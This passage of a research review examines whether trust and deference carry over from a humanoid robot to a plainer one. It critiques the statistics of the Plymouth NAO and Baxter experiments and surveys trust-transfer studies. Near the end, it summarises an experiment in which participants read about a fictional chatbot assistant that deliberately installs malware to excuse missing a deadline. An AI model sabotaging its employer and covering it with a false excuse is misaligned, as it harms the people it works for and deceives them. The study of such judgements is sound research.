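Suppose the two robots are equally credible and nothing carries over, but people who started with NAO give way 30 per cent of the time and those who started with Baxter 20 per cent. Baxter then scores 0.30 after NAO and 0.20 when it comes first, while NAO scores 0.30 when it comes first and 0.20 after Baxter. Baxter seems to gain from following NAO, NAO seems to lose from following Baxter, NAO scores higher than Baxter when each comes first, and the robots tie overall. Zanatto and colleagues reported this same pattern, so their three significant comparisons are much closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

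Chance differences between the randomly assigned groups are unlikely to explain the whole order effect. The reported p-value for the interaction is .012, and the difference in the 2016 experiment was also in favour of the humanoid-first group.

The 2016 experiment is less well controlled, however. Zanatto describes its two groups as taking part in a first and a second experiment. If the team ran these one after the other, it did not assign people to them at random. No group met the Scitos before the iCub, so the effect of playing twice does not cancel out either.

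In one 2019 result, social gaze raised NAO's change-rate only among people who met NAO first. This is hard to attribute to a group difference, because the gaze effect is a comparison of the same people's responses to two kinds of gaze. It suggests that meeting Baxter first changed how people responded to NAO.

### How medical researchers deal with carry-over

Medical researchers call this arrangement a crossover trial. One group of patients takes treatment A and then B, and another takes B and then A. Because each patient serves as their own comparison, such a trial can in theory be as precise as an ordinary trial with twice as many patients, according to *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (2015). The article also describes a parallel to Baxter's gain, in which a placebo taken after an active drug can appear to work if some of the drug's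 effect lasts into the second period.

Medical researchers usually regard carry-over as a nuisance, but the Plymouth researchers were studying it. The two-period design is poorly suited to measuring carry-over, because it gains precision by comparing each participant with themselves, whereas carry-over shows up only in comparisons between the groups.

In *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease*, Sparrow, DeMolles and colleagues (2023) simulated trials of 32 patients in which the true benefit of a treatment was 2 points and 1 point carried over. An analysis that ignored the carry-over estimated the benefit at 1.5 points, which was too low by half the carry-over.

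When Sparrow and colleagues added a term for carry-over to their analysis, the estimate was right on average but much less precise. In simulations where nothing carried over, adding the term cut the chance of detecting the treatment's benefit from 85 to 43 per cent.

In their real example, sixteen patients with Parkinson's disease did three months of balance exercises either before or after a period of usual care. Those who exercised first went from 21.4 to 25.0 on a balance test and still scored 24.1 after usual care. The researchers had measured everyone's balance at the start, when the other group scored 20.6, so they could see that the groups began at a similar level. The Plymouth researchers could not make this check because they had not measured how readily people gave way before they met a robot.

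Jiang and Chinchilli (2026), in *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials*, explain that effects of sequence, period and carry-over can be "aliased" with the effects of treatment, meaning that the effects cannot be estimated separately. To estimate a separate carry-over for each treatment, they require a "strongly balanced" design, in which every treatment follows itself as often as it follows each of the others. The Plymouth design was not strongly balanced, because Baxter never followed Baxter and NAO never followed NAO.

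### What else could pass from one game to the next

Even if the first robot caused the difference, people may have carried something other than a stereotype into the second game. The two games differed only in the robot and the objects, so people who had repeatedly given way to NAO, or resisted Baxter, may simply have gone on doing the same. Penn State's *Disadvantages*, a page from a statistics course, describes a similar case in which one educational test teaches people more than another, so those who take it first have learned more by the time they take the other.

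A habit of yielding would explain all the main change-rate results if NAO is more persuasive on first meeting. This explanation doesn't require people to see Baxter as humanlike, or even to put the two robots in the same category. It remains possible even though practice effects cancel, because the habit depends on which robot people met first and is therefore part of u and v.

A wish to appear consistent would have much the same effect. The experimenter placed each object on the table, so participants did not choose in private. Someone who had repeatedly rejected one robot's advice might feel awkward about deferring to the next. Participants also liked NAO more than Baxter, and a pleasant first game could have left them more agreeable in the second.

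If contrast between the robots made Baxter seem more like a tool after NAO, people should defer to it less. The change-rates for both robots moved in the opposite direction from what contrast predicts, so contrast cannot explain them. It could still have offset part of a larger carry-over, and it might outweigh the carry-over if the second machine looked much less human than Baxter.

According to the article, participants did not know the purpose of the study, but they may also have guessed what the researchers expected. They were from the university's School of Psychology, and they played the same game with two very different robots and filled in the same questionnaires after each. The obvious guess is that people prefer the humanoid, which could have inflated NAO's ratings. But few participants would have guessed that Baxter should do better when it came second.

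Baxter's higher ratings after NAO are the best evidence for a stereotype, because a habit of yielding does not obviously make a robot seem more humanlike or likeable. A mixture of more ordinary causes could also produce them. In the algebra above, if people rate any robot slightly higher in the second game, and the NAO-first group happens to be more generous by the same amount, Baxter gains twice that amount and NAO does not change, as in the questionnaires. This would take a coincidence, so the stereotype explanation remains more natural for the ratings than for the change-rates.

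If a stereotype caused both order effects, the people who found Baxter most humanlike after meeting NAO should also have deferred to it most. Zanatto and colleagues do not report testing this.

Some of these possibilities would be easier to separate if other participants had met the same type of robot twice. In the 2019 experiment, all 15 people who met Baxter second had met NAO first. If another group had met one Baxter and then another, researchers could compare second-game scores for Baxter between groups that differed only in which robot came first, without assuming that practice affects both robots equally. The first game would also provide a check, because two groups that both start with Baxter should give way to it about equally often.

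This control would not rule out habit, though, because people who start with NAO would still have had more practice at yielding than people who start with Baxter.

### How large an effect thirty people can reveal

A study's power is its chance of finding an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. For a comparison of two groups at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

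2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²,

where 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the target of 80 per cent. An effect of d = 1 needs about 16 people per group. With 15 per group, the smallest effect that the comparison would reliably detect is therefore slightly above 1.

The meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues found that humanlike design had an average effect of 0.32 on behaviour. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 155 people per group, ten times as many as the Plymouth study had. With 15 per group, researchers would detect it about one time in seven. The average is for people's responses to the humanlike robot itself, and an effect that carries over to a second robot is unlikely to be larger.

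The interaction test is somewhat more sensitive because it uses both games. If the two carry-overs were in opposite directions, each 0.32 in size, and people's change rates in the two games correlated at 0.5, the test would need about 116 people per group.

Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. A difference between two groups of 15 reaches significance only if the observed d is at least 0.75, more than twice the pooled effect. If the 2019 follow-up comparisons were ordinary t-tests between groups of that size, their p-values correspond to a d of about 1.0 for Baxter's gain, 0.8 for NAO's loss and 1.2 for NAO's lead on first meeting. These are far larger than the usual effects of humanlike design, so a larger replication would probably find smaller effects, even if the effects are real.

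Zanatto's own calculation that 25 people would be enough relied on the 2016 result and treated an r² of 0.54 as a medium-sized effect. That figure means the statistical model accounted for more than half of the variation in the change-rate, which would be very large for a psychological experiment. But the model also included a term for each participant, so the figure does not measure how much the order of meeting mattered, and much of it may reflect the fact that some people yield more than others.

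*THRIVE*, the Health Research Authority's public summary of the research project, calls the first experiment a pilot, and fifteen people per group is reasonable for a pilot. But an effect estimated from groups that small is too imprecise to use in planning the next study.

### Checking the reported statistics

The 2016 paper reports two F-tests, F(1, 28) = 6.71 and F(1, 28) = 8.13, with the degrees of freedom expected from two groups of 15. Recalculating them gives p = .015 for 6.71 and p = .008 for 8.13. The paper appears to have swapped the two p-values. Both are below .05, so the error does not change the conclusion.

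In the 2019 analysis, the researchers used forward stepwise selection, in which a program starts from a simple model and adds terms that improve its fit. This usually makes p-values too small, because the test does not account for the search that picked the terms. They also report the robot-by-order interaction as a chi-square of 10.93 with three degrees of freedom, but an interaction between two robots and two positions has only one.

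The test most likely compared a model with no effects to one containing the robot, the order and their interaction, which makes three terms. The other change-rate tests fit this reading. The robot-by-gaze and three-way tests have two degrees of freedom each, and 3 + 2 + 2 makes 7, the total number of effects in a design with two robots, two positions and two kinds of gaze. The final model therefore seems to contain every effect, so model selection would have done little to distort the results.

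However, the p-value of .012 is for all three terms together. The article says that neither the robot nor the order had a significant effect of its own, so each should have contributed less than 3.84 to the total. If both came close to that limit, about 3.25 would be left for the interaction, which gives p = .07. If neither contributed anything, the interaction would have p = .001. The crossing pattern in the averages suggests that the true value is closer to .001, but a direct test of the interaction would have settled the question.

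The article does not report degrees of freedom for the follow-up comparisons. Each participant experienced both kinds of gaze and so could have supplied more than one change-rate per robot. If the comparisons treated these rates as coming from separate people, their p-values are too small. The article also gives the model's r² as 0.56, while Zanatto's thesis gives 0.46 with otherwise identical results. One of these figures is presumably a typing error.

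### What people did and what they reported

Zanatto and colleagues reply in general terms that questionnaires can miss what shows up in behaviour, and this would also apply to the null result on the credibility scale. They call the change-rate an implicit measure of credibility.

In support, they cite a 2005 meta-analysis of the Implicit Association Test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people sort words and pictures, a speed they have little control over. In the price game, the robot asked people outright whether they wanted to change their choice, and they had time to decide. The change-rate measures behaviour, but it is no more hidden from the participant than a questionnaire answer.

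Questionnaires in the same experiment also showed differences between NAO and Baxter in likeability, anthropomorphism and trust (p < .001 for each). Anyone who attributes the result to insensitive questionnaires has to explain why only the credibility and intelligence scales failed.

Chita-Tegmark and colleagues found that many people think words such as "truthful" do not apply to robots, which could have made the scale's character items less sensitive. This does not explain the flat results for competence and intelligence, which people are generally willing to rate in robots.

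Thirty people rating both robots would usually be enough to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation between the robots, but an order effect would have to be about twice as large to be detected as reliably. The null result is therefore evidence against NAO seeming much more credible than Baxter, but it gives little evidence about whether one robot's credibility carried over to the other.

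If people deferred to NAO out of politeness, the experiment would show that deference carries over from one robot to the next, but not that people believe the second robot more. That carry-over could still matter in a care home.

### The "priming" label

The title of the 2016 paper calls the effect priming, and the idea has spread. In a doctoral dissertation, Zerka (2023) presents priming as a way to change how people react to robots, and sees signs that more humanlike robots affect later interactions with less humanlike ones. In psychology, priming means that exposure to one thing influences how a person responds to another, often without the person noticing. "Social priming" refers to bolder claims that briefly thinking about a type of person changes how people behave.

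Zanatto and colleagues cite a famous example when they discuss the gaze results. In 1998, Ap Dijksterhuis and Ad van Knippenberg reported that people who had thought about professors did better on a trivia quiz than people who had thought about football hooligans, by about 13 percentage points. In 2018, Michael O'Donnell, Leif Nelson and colleagues pooled repetitions of the experiment from 23 laboratories, with 4,493 participants, and found a difference of 0.14 percentage points.

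This failure weakens the theory more than it weakens the Plymouth results. Participants in the trivia study only imagined a professor, and the quiz had nothing to do with professors. At Plymouth, people played 22 rounds with one robot and then the same game with another. Ordinary learning from one robot could easily influence how people treat a similar one. Social priming research is relevant mainly as a lesson about method, since much of it, like the Plymouth work, relied on small samples and surprising results.

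Zanatto's thesis also cites a 2010 experiment in which seeing American Indian icons made people more willing to endorse stereotypes about Asian Americans. She offers it as evidence that exposure to a stereotype affects judgements beyond the original group. But that effect crossed from one category of people to another, whereas in the Plymouth account the effect depends on shared membership of a category. If a humanoid worked in the same way as the icons, it might make anything that talks seem more human, including a machine that nobody regards as a robot.

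### An experiment that could settle the matter

A better experiment would separate the effect of meeting a humanoid from the effect of practice in following its advice. Participants would first have a short conversation with either a humanlike or a plain robot, with no advice or disagreement. The researchers would use several robots of each type so that the result did not depend on one machine. Participants would then play the price game with either a plain robot they had not met or a tablet that gave the same advice in the same voice. The group that met two plain robots would be the missing control.

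The rival explanations predict different results for people who start with a humanoid, compared with those who start with a plain robot:

| Explanation | Response to the plain robot | Response to the tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised stereotype of robots | More yielding | Little or no change |
| Habit of yielding, or wish to be consistent | No change, because nobody has yielded yet | No change |
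| Good mood, or a general readiness to see machines as human | More yielding | More yielding |
| Contrast between robots | Less yielding | Little or no change |

Before meeting any robot, all participants would play a few rounds with written advice, to show whether the groups differed in how readily they gave way. Participants would enter their choices privately, and a different experimenter would run the second part as an apparently separate study, which would make the hypothesis harder to guess. The second adviser would be right in some of its objections and wrong in others, so researchers could see whether people were believing it more or merely giving in more. Some participants would return a day later to test whether the effect lasts, as a care home would need it to.

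The team would have to choose its main test and sample size in advance. If a humanoid raised yielding to the plain robot by d = 0.32 and had no effect on the tablet, detecting that difference with 80 per cent power would take about 307 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 1,230 in all. If yielding in the written-advice rounds correlated at 0.6 with later yielding, adjusting for it would reduce the total to about 790. One laboratory would struggle to run that many sessions with physical robots, so several would probably have to share the work.

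## Other tests of trust passing between machines

Other researchers have studied whether people's trust in one machine affects their trust in another, or in the same machine when it takes on a new job. Most of them focused on how well a machine does its work, and none of the experiments below varied how humanlike the first machine looked. The experiments show how readily trust spreads and what limits it, but they are only indirect evidence about whether a humanoid makes a plainer robot more credible.

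### From one device to the next

Okuoka, Enami and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-device trust transfer*, showed computer-animated videos to 600 people who read Japanese. Everyone watched a small self-driving car park without hitting the cones around its space. Before and after watching the car, some people rated a self-driving truck that also had to park, and others rated a drone that had to carry luggage across a city. They rated on seven-point scales whether the device could be trusted and whether it would succeed at its task.

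Trust in the second device rose on both questions after people watched the car succeed (p < .001 for each). The average rise was modest, about a third of the standard deviation of individual changes. It was no larger for the truck than for the drone, although Okuoka and colleagues had expected trust to pass more easily between similar devices. One participant expected the drone to work well because the parking had gone smoothly. Others regarded both tasks as automatic driving, so the two devices may not have seemed so different to them.

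The experiment had no group that rated the second device twice without watching the car in between. People may therefore have given higher ratings the second time partly because they had become more comfortable with the task. The car also never failed in the main video, so the results do not show whether distrust passes between devices in the same way.

There is some evidence that distrust passes between machines. *One Bad Apple* (2024), as summarized in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), found in an experiment that poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. The proposed explanation is that a bad experience lowers people's confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together.

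A bachelor's thesis from Radboud University in the Netherlands comes closer to the question of humanlikeness. De Bruijn (2013), in *The Base of Trust in Human - Robot Interaction*, showed people two film clips of robots and asked them about the second. The robot in the first clip varied in how well it did its task and how fluently it moved. People found the second robot less trustworthy when the first had done its task badly, which fits the other results on performance. But they also found it less trustworthy when the first had moved fluently than when it had moved clumsily.

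Fluent movement is related to humanlikeness, though distinct from it. One of the five Godspeed items for anthropomorphism runs from "moving rigidly" to "moving elegantly". People seem to have judged the second robot's movement against the first's, so a fluent first robot did not help the second, as it should have if a humanlike robot simply made the next one seem more human. People may treat a robot's success as information about what robots can do, and how it moves as a standard for the next robot.

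This is a student project that used film clips, so it cannot outweigh the Plymouth experiments. But it suggests that different qualities of the first robot could push judgements of the second in opposite directions. A humanoid that moves gracefully and gives good advice might have both effects at once.

### Separate identities

People may be less likely to carry trust from one machine to another if they see the two as separate individuals. Okuoka and colleagues tested this by adding cartoon agents that floated above the devices and appeared to operate them. In one version, each device had its own agent, Blue or Yellow, with a distinct voice and appearance. In another, a single agent moved from the car to the second device. A third version had no agents.

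General trust in the second device rose less when each device had its own agent than when one agent moved between them (p = .023). Trust still rose significantly with separate agents (p = .001), so they weakened the transfer without blocking it, although the article's summary describes them as preventing it. The type of agent accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in how much general trust changed, and it made no significant difference to whether people expected the device to succeed.

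The moving agent did not increase trust significantly more than having no agent. Okuoka and colleagues point out that they never told participants who saw no agent that the two devices were different, and did not check whether people had noticed. Some participants may have assumed that a single system controlled everything they saw.

Moore, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet My Sidekick!*, gave one robot two identities. The robot was a Stretch, which has wheels, a camera for a head and a single arm with a gripper. One group of 12 people met it with a single identity, called Ping. A second group met Ping and Pong, which shared control of the whole body. A third group also met both, but Ping controlled the head and wheels, while Pong controlled the arm and spoke through a cheap speaker on the wrist.

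The robot then made planned mistakes. In a sorting task, it twice failed to grasp a block and later dropped another off the table. In the group where Pong ran the arm, eight of the 12 people blamed Pong alone, while in the group where the two shared control, eight of the 12 blamed both (p = .04). In a second task, the robot swept everyone's blocks off the table, and the groups no longer differed significantly in whom they blamed. Moore and colleagues suggest this was because the sweep also involved turning the base, which was Ping's responsibility.

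Blaming Pong did not clearly protect people's trust in Ping. In the planned analyses, giving the two identities separate parts of the robot's body had no detectable effect on trust or on how competent the robot seemed. A difference appeared only in a follow-up analysis, after the researchers swapped the answers of four people who seemed to have confused the two names. In that analysis, Pong's reliability rating fell from 4.53 to 3.10 out of 7 over the session, while Ping's did not change significantly.

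That analysis combined both groups that met Ping and Pong, and the way the two divided the body was not part of the best-fitting model. Two names and slightly different voices may therefore have been enough for people to judge Ping and Pong separately. Moore and colleagues reasonably treat the result as preliminary, since the analysis was unplanned and covered 24 people.

Engineers designing cars and other products with several automated parts face the same problem. A driver whose adaptive cruise control fails may lose trust only in the cruise control, or in the car's other automated systems too. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, call the first response component-specific trust and the second system-wide trust. Their title describes using humanlike design to strengthen component-specific trust, which is almost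 the reverse of the Plymouth proposal. If humanlike features help people see each part as an individual, they could stop people's opinion of one part from spreading to the rest.

Both robots in the Plymouth experiments had the same voice, so participants could have taken the second for the first in another body, like the agent that moved between devices in the videos. If so, part of what carried over was an opinion of one character rather than a stereotype about robots. Giving the second robot its own name and voice would test this.

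### When one robot is polite to another

In the experiments described so far, the first machine did not interact with the second. Tan and colleagues studied a receptionist robot that handed people over to a guide robot. They used Baxter as the receptionist and called it humanoid, although it was the less humanlike of the two robots used at Plymouth. The guide was a small wheeled robot that could only beep.

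The 36 people with valid sessions each took part in three versions of the handover, in varying order. In the "social" version, Baxter greeted the guide, said "please" when making its request and thanked it. In the "direct" version, it gave the guide a plain instruction. In the "representative" version, it spoke only to the person, on the guide's behalf. The researchers put different coloured accessories on the guide each time so that it would seem to be a new robot.

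People rated the guide's warmth at 3.45 out of 9 when Baxter had been sociable towards it and 2.67 when Baxter had only spoken on its behalf (p = .004). Its likeability ratings were 5.04 and 3.99 respectively (p = .002). Ratings of the direct version did not differ reliably from those of the other two. Of the 36 people, 24 said they would prefer the guide that Baxter had treated sociably.

Trust in the guide and its perceived competence did not change reliably. Tan and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, meaning the scores were already too high to rise much. Trust averaged 6.0 out of 7, perhaps because the guide had already led people successfully in a practice run. Perceived competence averaged 6.6 out of 9, so it had more room to rise.

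The questionnaire results from the second Plymouth experiment were similar. People who had just met NAO rated Baxter as more likeable and humanlike, but no more trustworthy or credible. They did defer to Baxter more often, but Tan and colleagues relied mainly on questionnaires and did not test whether people would follow the guide's advice.

The handover experiment is well designed to test generalisation, because the plain robot stayed the same and only what people saw beforehand changed. But the researchers varied how Baxter treated the guide, not how Baxter looked. People may therefore have concluded that this particular guide was the kind of thing one thanks, rather than that robots in general are like people.

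### The same robot on a new task

In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019) tested how far trust in a machine spreads from one task to another, with 32 people in two settings. In one, a Fetch robot, which has wheels and an arm, picked up objects and moved around a mock apartment. In the other, people wearing a virtual-reality headset sat in a simulated self-driving car that parked or handled junctions and lane merges.

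In each setting, participants first sorted 12 tasks into groups by type and difficulty. They rated their trust in the robot on three of the tasks, watched it succeed or fail at two others, and rated the same three again. The researchers could then compare how much trust changed for tasks similar to the ones people had watched and for dissimilar tasks.

Trust carried over more between similar tasks. After the household demonstrations, people's trust in the robot on a task of the same type differed from their trust in it on the task they had watched by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale. For a task of the other type, the difference was 1.78 points. Trust also changed more for similar tasks than for dissimilar ones.

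Difficulty also mattered. People who saw the car succeed at a hard manoeuvre trusted it with easier ones, but seeing it succeed at an easy manoeuvre had less effect on their trust in harder ones. The average gaps in trust were 1.25 and 2.43 points, respectively. Soh and colleagues report the same pattern for household tasks, although the article appears to have swapped the two averages. Conversely, people who saw the robot fail at an easy task also seemed to doubt it on hard ones, but this result was not significant.

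Soh and colleagues also conclude that some trust passed between tasks of different types, because the average change was greater than zero. But they measured the size of each change without regard to its direction, so random wavering between two answers would also produce an average above zero.

The researchers then built mathematical models of the process. In one, a person's expectations follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. How much the evidence from one task counts for another depends on their similarity,

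k = exp(−d²),

where d is the distance between the two tasks on a kind of mental map, which the model estimates from people's ratings. Suppose that a person has seen the robot do one thing, and do it well. If another task is close to it, with d = 0.5, then k is about 0.78, and expectations for that task rise by 78 per cent as much as for the task the person watched. If d = 2, the figure is only about 2 per cent. The model then converts these expectations into a probability that the robot will succeed.

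Soh and colleagues note that the model could include the robot's characteristics as well as the task. The distance d would then also measure how different two robots seem, which would quantify the Plymouth assumption about shared categories. A humanoid would strongly affect opinions of a similar robot and hardly affect opinions of a factory arm. The truck and drone results do not fit this idea well, since trust passed about equally to both, but the researchers did not measure how different the devices seemed to participants.

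In *Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments*, Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2024) found much less transfer. In their first study, 26 people spent three minutes in a virtual spaceship, where they told a robot with a welding tool to repair damaged tubes. They then moved to a virtual warehouse and rated how much they would trust the same robot with ten new tasks, such as stacking boxes. Another 25 people went straight to the warehouse and only saw the robot standing there.

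Average trust across the ten tasks hardly differed between the two groups, with medians of 3.40 and 3.30 out of 5. The one clear exception was fixing broken equipment, for which the median was 3.5 among people who had worked with the robot and 2 among those who had not (p = .006). Law and colleagues suggest that the first group knew about the welder hidden inside the robot's body. If so, they carried a fact about the robot from the spaceship to the warehouse rather than a general impression of it.

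In the second study, another 29 people met a faulty version of the robot, which misheard a command, failed to recognise a damaged tube and got its welder stuck. They trusted it in the warehouse about as much as the other groups did. The faults all occurred in a short training session and the robot recovered from each one, so people may not have thought it was unreliable.

The third study tested whether similarity between tasks explained people's trust. For each of four pairs of warehouse tasks, 52 people watched videos of the robot doing one task, rated how much they trusted it to do the other, and later rated how similar the two were. Similarity did not predict trust overall. Law and colleagues then analyzed each person separately and found that higher similarity went with higher trust for 12 people, with lower trust for 23, and with neither for 17. They conclude that transfer depends on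 the individual, and that no single factor would lead everyone to make the right inferences about a robot.

That conclusion goes further than the data allow. Four pairs of ratings are too few to establish how any one person thinks, and chance would produce a mixture of upward and downward trends even if similarity had no effect on anyone. People also did not rate the second task before they saw the video, so someone might have trusted the robot to label items only because labelling seemed easy.

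The first study was also small. With about 25 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a moderate amount of transfer. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that an impression will carry over to a new setting. Soh and colleagues kept their robot in one place and had people sort the tasks into groups beforehand, which may have encouraged people to use those groups when they rated the robot. Law and colleagues moved people to a new place, and the researchers, not the participants, decided which tasks were alike.

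Law and colleagues also suggest that people assume a robot can do whatever its surroundings require, because they think someone must have put it there for a purpose. A patient who meets a lifting robot on a hospital ward may then trust it because it is there, regardless of which robot she met before.

The largest recent experiment on new tasks used a simulated AI system without a body. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people use it to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images, with a different fixed accuracy for each task. Participants estimated its accuracy as they went along. Someone who finished a task with an estimate 10 points higher than another person's typically began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Some of this link could reflect a general disposition, since people more inclined to trust automation also started with higher expectations.

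Biswas and colleagues treat this carry-over of trust as irrational, because a rational user would start afresh when a system's accuracy varies by task. But in the model by Soh and colleagues, a rational person would carry over some trust, since success at one task is evidence about similar ones. Whether the carry-over is a mistake depends on how closely the system's abilities are actually related.

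The figure of 3 to 4 points also gives a rough idea of how quickly a first impression might fade. If the same proportion carried over each time, a 10-point advantage after the first task would shrink to less than 2 points by the start of the third. A humanoid's influence on a plain robot may not fade at the same rate, but if it did, introducing people to care robots through a humanoid would help most in the first few encounters.

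### Experience with robots in general

Sanders, MacArthur and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and prior experience in human-robot interaction*, compared people with and without experience of robots. They expected the experienced people to trust a robot more after watching it complete a task, to see less difference between a robot and a human doing the same task, and to have better attitudes towards robots in general. The results went in the expected directions, but not all were statistically significant. Soh and colleagues also found that people with more experience of robots trusted theirs more at the start, though the association was only moderately strong.

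Neither finding shows that experience causes trust, because people who like robots are more likely to seek them out. But if experience does cause trust, meeting any robot, humanlike or not, might make a person more comfortable with the next one. The participants in the second Plymouth experiment had no experience of robots, so a first meeting probably matters most for people like them.

### What the researchers varied

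The table shows what differed between the conditions of each experiment, and whether people then judged a different machine or the same one.

| Study | What people judged next | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Okuoka and colleagues | A different device | How alike the devices were, and whether they shared an agent |
| de Bruijn | A second robot | The first robot's success and its fluency of movement |
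| Tan and colleagues | A second robot | How sociably the first robot treated it, and how openly the two shared information |
| Moore and colleagues | Another identity in the same robot | The number of identities and what each controlled |
| Soh and colleagues | The same robot on a new task | The robot's success, and the type and difficulty of the task |
| Law and colleagues, first two studies | The same robot in a new place | Whether people had worked with the robot, and whether it had made errors |
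| Biswas and colleagues | The same AI system on a new task | The system's accuracy on each task |

Most of these researchers varied either how well a machine performed or how closely one machine seemed connected to another. The fluency of de Bruijn's robot and the manners of Baxter were closest to humanlike behaviour, and they had opposite effects. Unlike the Plymouth researchers, none of them compared people who had met a humanlike machine with people who had met a plain one.

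Performance is unlikely to explain the Plymouth results, because both robots followed the same kind of script and neither gave better advice. The wider research therefore does not confirm that humanlikeness passes from one robot to another, but it does support one assumption behind that claim, that people can treat quite different machines as related. If a parked car can make a drone seem more trustworthy, NAO could plausibly affect how people respond to Baxter.

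The same research suggests a cheaper alternative to the Plymouth proposal. A care home could show new residents a plain robot safely lifting a heavy load, which might make them more willing to trust it, or a similar machine, with an easier task. To find out whether a humanoid adds anything, researchers would need to compare people who first meet a humanoid with people who first watch a plain robot do its job well.

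## Judging a whole category by one agent

The Plymouth explanation assumes that people put a humanoid and a plainer robot in the same category, and that what they learn about one member affects how they see the rest. Psychologists have tested a similar idea by having people read about one agent's conduct and then judge its whole group or another member of it. Most of these written scenarios concern software rather than robots, and bad conduct rather than good. But some participants read the same story about a human, a comparison that the robot experiments lack.

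### One assistant's sabotage

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports two online experiments in the United States on "moral spillover", the spread of a moral judgement from one individual to others. It cites an earlier example in which people held a criminal's blood relatives responsible for the crime.

In the first experiment, 720 people read about an office assistant that did calculations and searched for information. Some read that it was a chatbot and others that it was a human. On the day of an important deadline, the assistant either downloaded specialised software in the usual way or deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. The sabotage disrupted the whole department's work.

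Participants then rated the assistant and its group, either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants in general. On seven-point scales, they rated how likely the group was to act immorally, how likely it was to act morally, and how much moral concern it deserved.

In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, which people in a pilot study had found neither strongly human nor strongly machinelike. Every participant rated two much broader groups, "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general", whichever kind of assistant they had read about.

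The table shows the average rating of each group after the neutral story and then after the sabotage.

| Rating of the group | Chatbot assistants (first experiment) | Human assistants (first experiment) | AIs in general (second experiment) | Humans in general (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to act immorally | 2.74, then 3.93 | 2.67, then 3.49 | 2.51, then 3.61 | 4.05, then 4.15 |
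| Likely to act morally | 4.63, then 4.08 | 5.05, then 4.40 | 4.95, then 4.73 | 4.44, then 4.50 |
| Deserving of moral concern | 3.82, then 3.45 | 5.89, then 5.53 | 4.28, then 3.65 | 6.59, then 6.34 |

In the first experiment, one assistant's sabotage worsened all three ratings of its group. Manoli and colleagues measured the effect with partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that the sabotage explains after other factors are set aside. It was .13 for immoral conduct, .06 for moral conduct and .02 for moral concern, which by convention range from nearly large to small. The effect on the group did not differ significantly between chatbots and humans on any of the ratings, although the difference was close to significant for immoral conduct (p = .07).

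In the second experiment, judgments of one agent still spread to AIs in general but largely stopped spreading to humans in general. Ezal's sabotage raised people's expectations of immoral conduct by 1.10 points for AIs in general and by only 0.10 points for humans in general. Judging by the standard errors in the article, the effect sizes (d) are about 0.8 and 0.1. The rating of the artificial Ezal itself rose by 2.79 points, so the change for AIs in general was about two-fifths as large as the change for that one AI.

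The results for the other two ratings are less clear, partly because of apparent errors in the article. In the first experiment, the neutral averages for moral conduct seem to be swapped between chatbots and humans, and the table above shows them in the order that fits the overall averages. In the second, the averages for AIs in general are 4.95 and 4.73, but the article gives a combined average of 4.71, which is impossible because it is lower than both. The test of whether the spread differed between AIs and humans also has the same F value (28.50) for moral and immoral conduct, which looks like a copying mistake.

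Manoli and colleagues report no significant drop in moral concern for humans in general (p = .47). But people largely agreed that humans deserve moral concern, so even a small drop stands out. The drop of 0.25 points is about 3.5 times its standard error when calculated from the figures for humans alone. The researchers' test probably missed it because it pooled the ratings of humans with the much more varied ratings of AIs. Some of the effect may therefore have spread to humans in general too. The ratings of immoral conduct are the best evidence for a double standard.

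Reading about sabotage could also have made people think worse of everyone. But the results held when Manoli and colleagues took into account how participants rated the group that Ezal did not belong to.

Their explanation is that people see AIs as more alike than humans. Psychologists have long found that people consider members of other groups more similar to one another than members of their own, a tendency known as out-group homogeneity. People know that humans vary widely in moral character, so one dishonest human assistant is weak evidence about the rest. Most people have much less experience of AIs, so one example may shape their view of all of them.

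Manoli and colleagues present this as speculation, and they did not measure how alike people thought AIs were. They also changed the assistant's name, the breadth of the groups and the number of groups rated together in one step, so any of these changes could explain why judgments of one human did not spread to other humans. The broader group might be enough to explain it, since one personal assistant is a reasonable sample of personal assistants but a poor sample of humanity.

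Some people also found the scenarios confusing. The researchers excluded about a sixth of their recruits in the first experiment and a fifth in the second, mostly for giving incomplete answers or failing checks on what they had read. More people than expected failed a question about whether the assistant was a human or an AI, perhaps because a chatbot that sabotages its employer to avoid work is hard to imagine as a machine.

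### Failures that count against other algorithms

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) had already measured how similar people think algorithms are to one another. They ran 13 experiments with 3,724 people, mostly about errors in government services. In one, 205 people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly home care had fallen from 56 hours to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations for the state of Kentucky.

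People expected the second algorithm to fail more than they expected the second person to, with average ratings of 5.32 and 4.84 out of 7 (d = 0.36). The effect size was almost the same in a nationally representative sample (d = 0.35) and among people who worked or had trained in technology (d = 0.34). Across the experiments, d ranged from about 0.3 to 1.0.

In another experiment, Longoni and colleagues asked 502 people how similar the algorithms, or the people, doing this kind of work were to one another. Participants rated the algorithms as more alike (5.60) than the people (4.46), a large difference (d = 0.96). Perceived similarity statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected failure. Participants' knowledge of AI, measured with 16 questions, made no difference. However, participants rated similarity after predicting the second failure, so some may have called the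 algorithms alike to justify their prediction.

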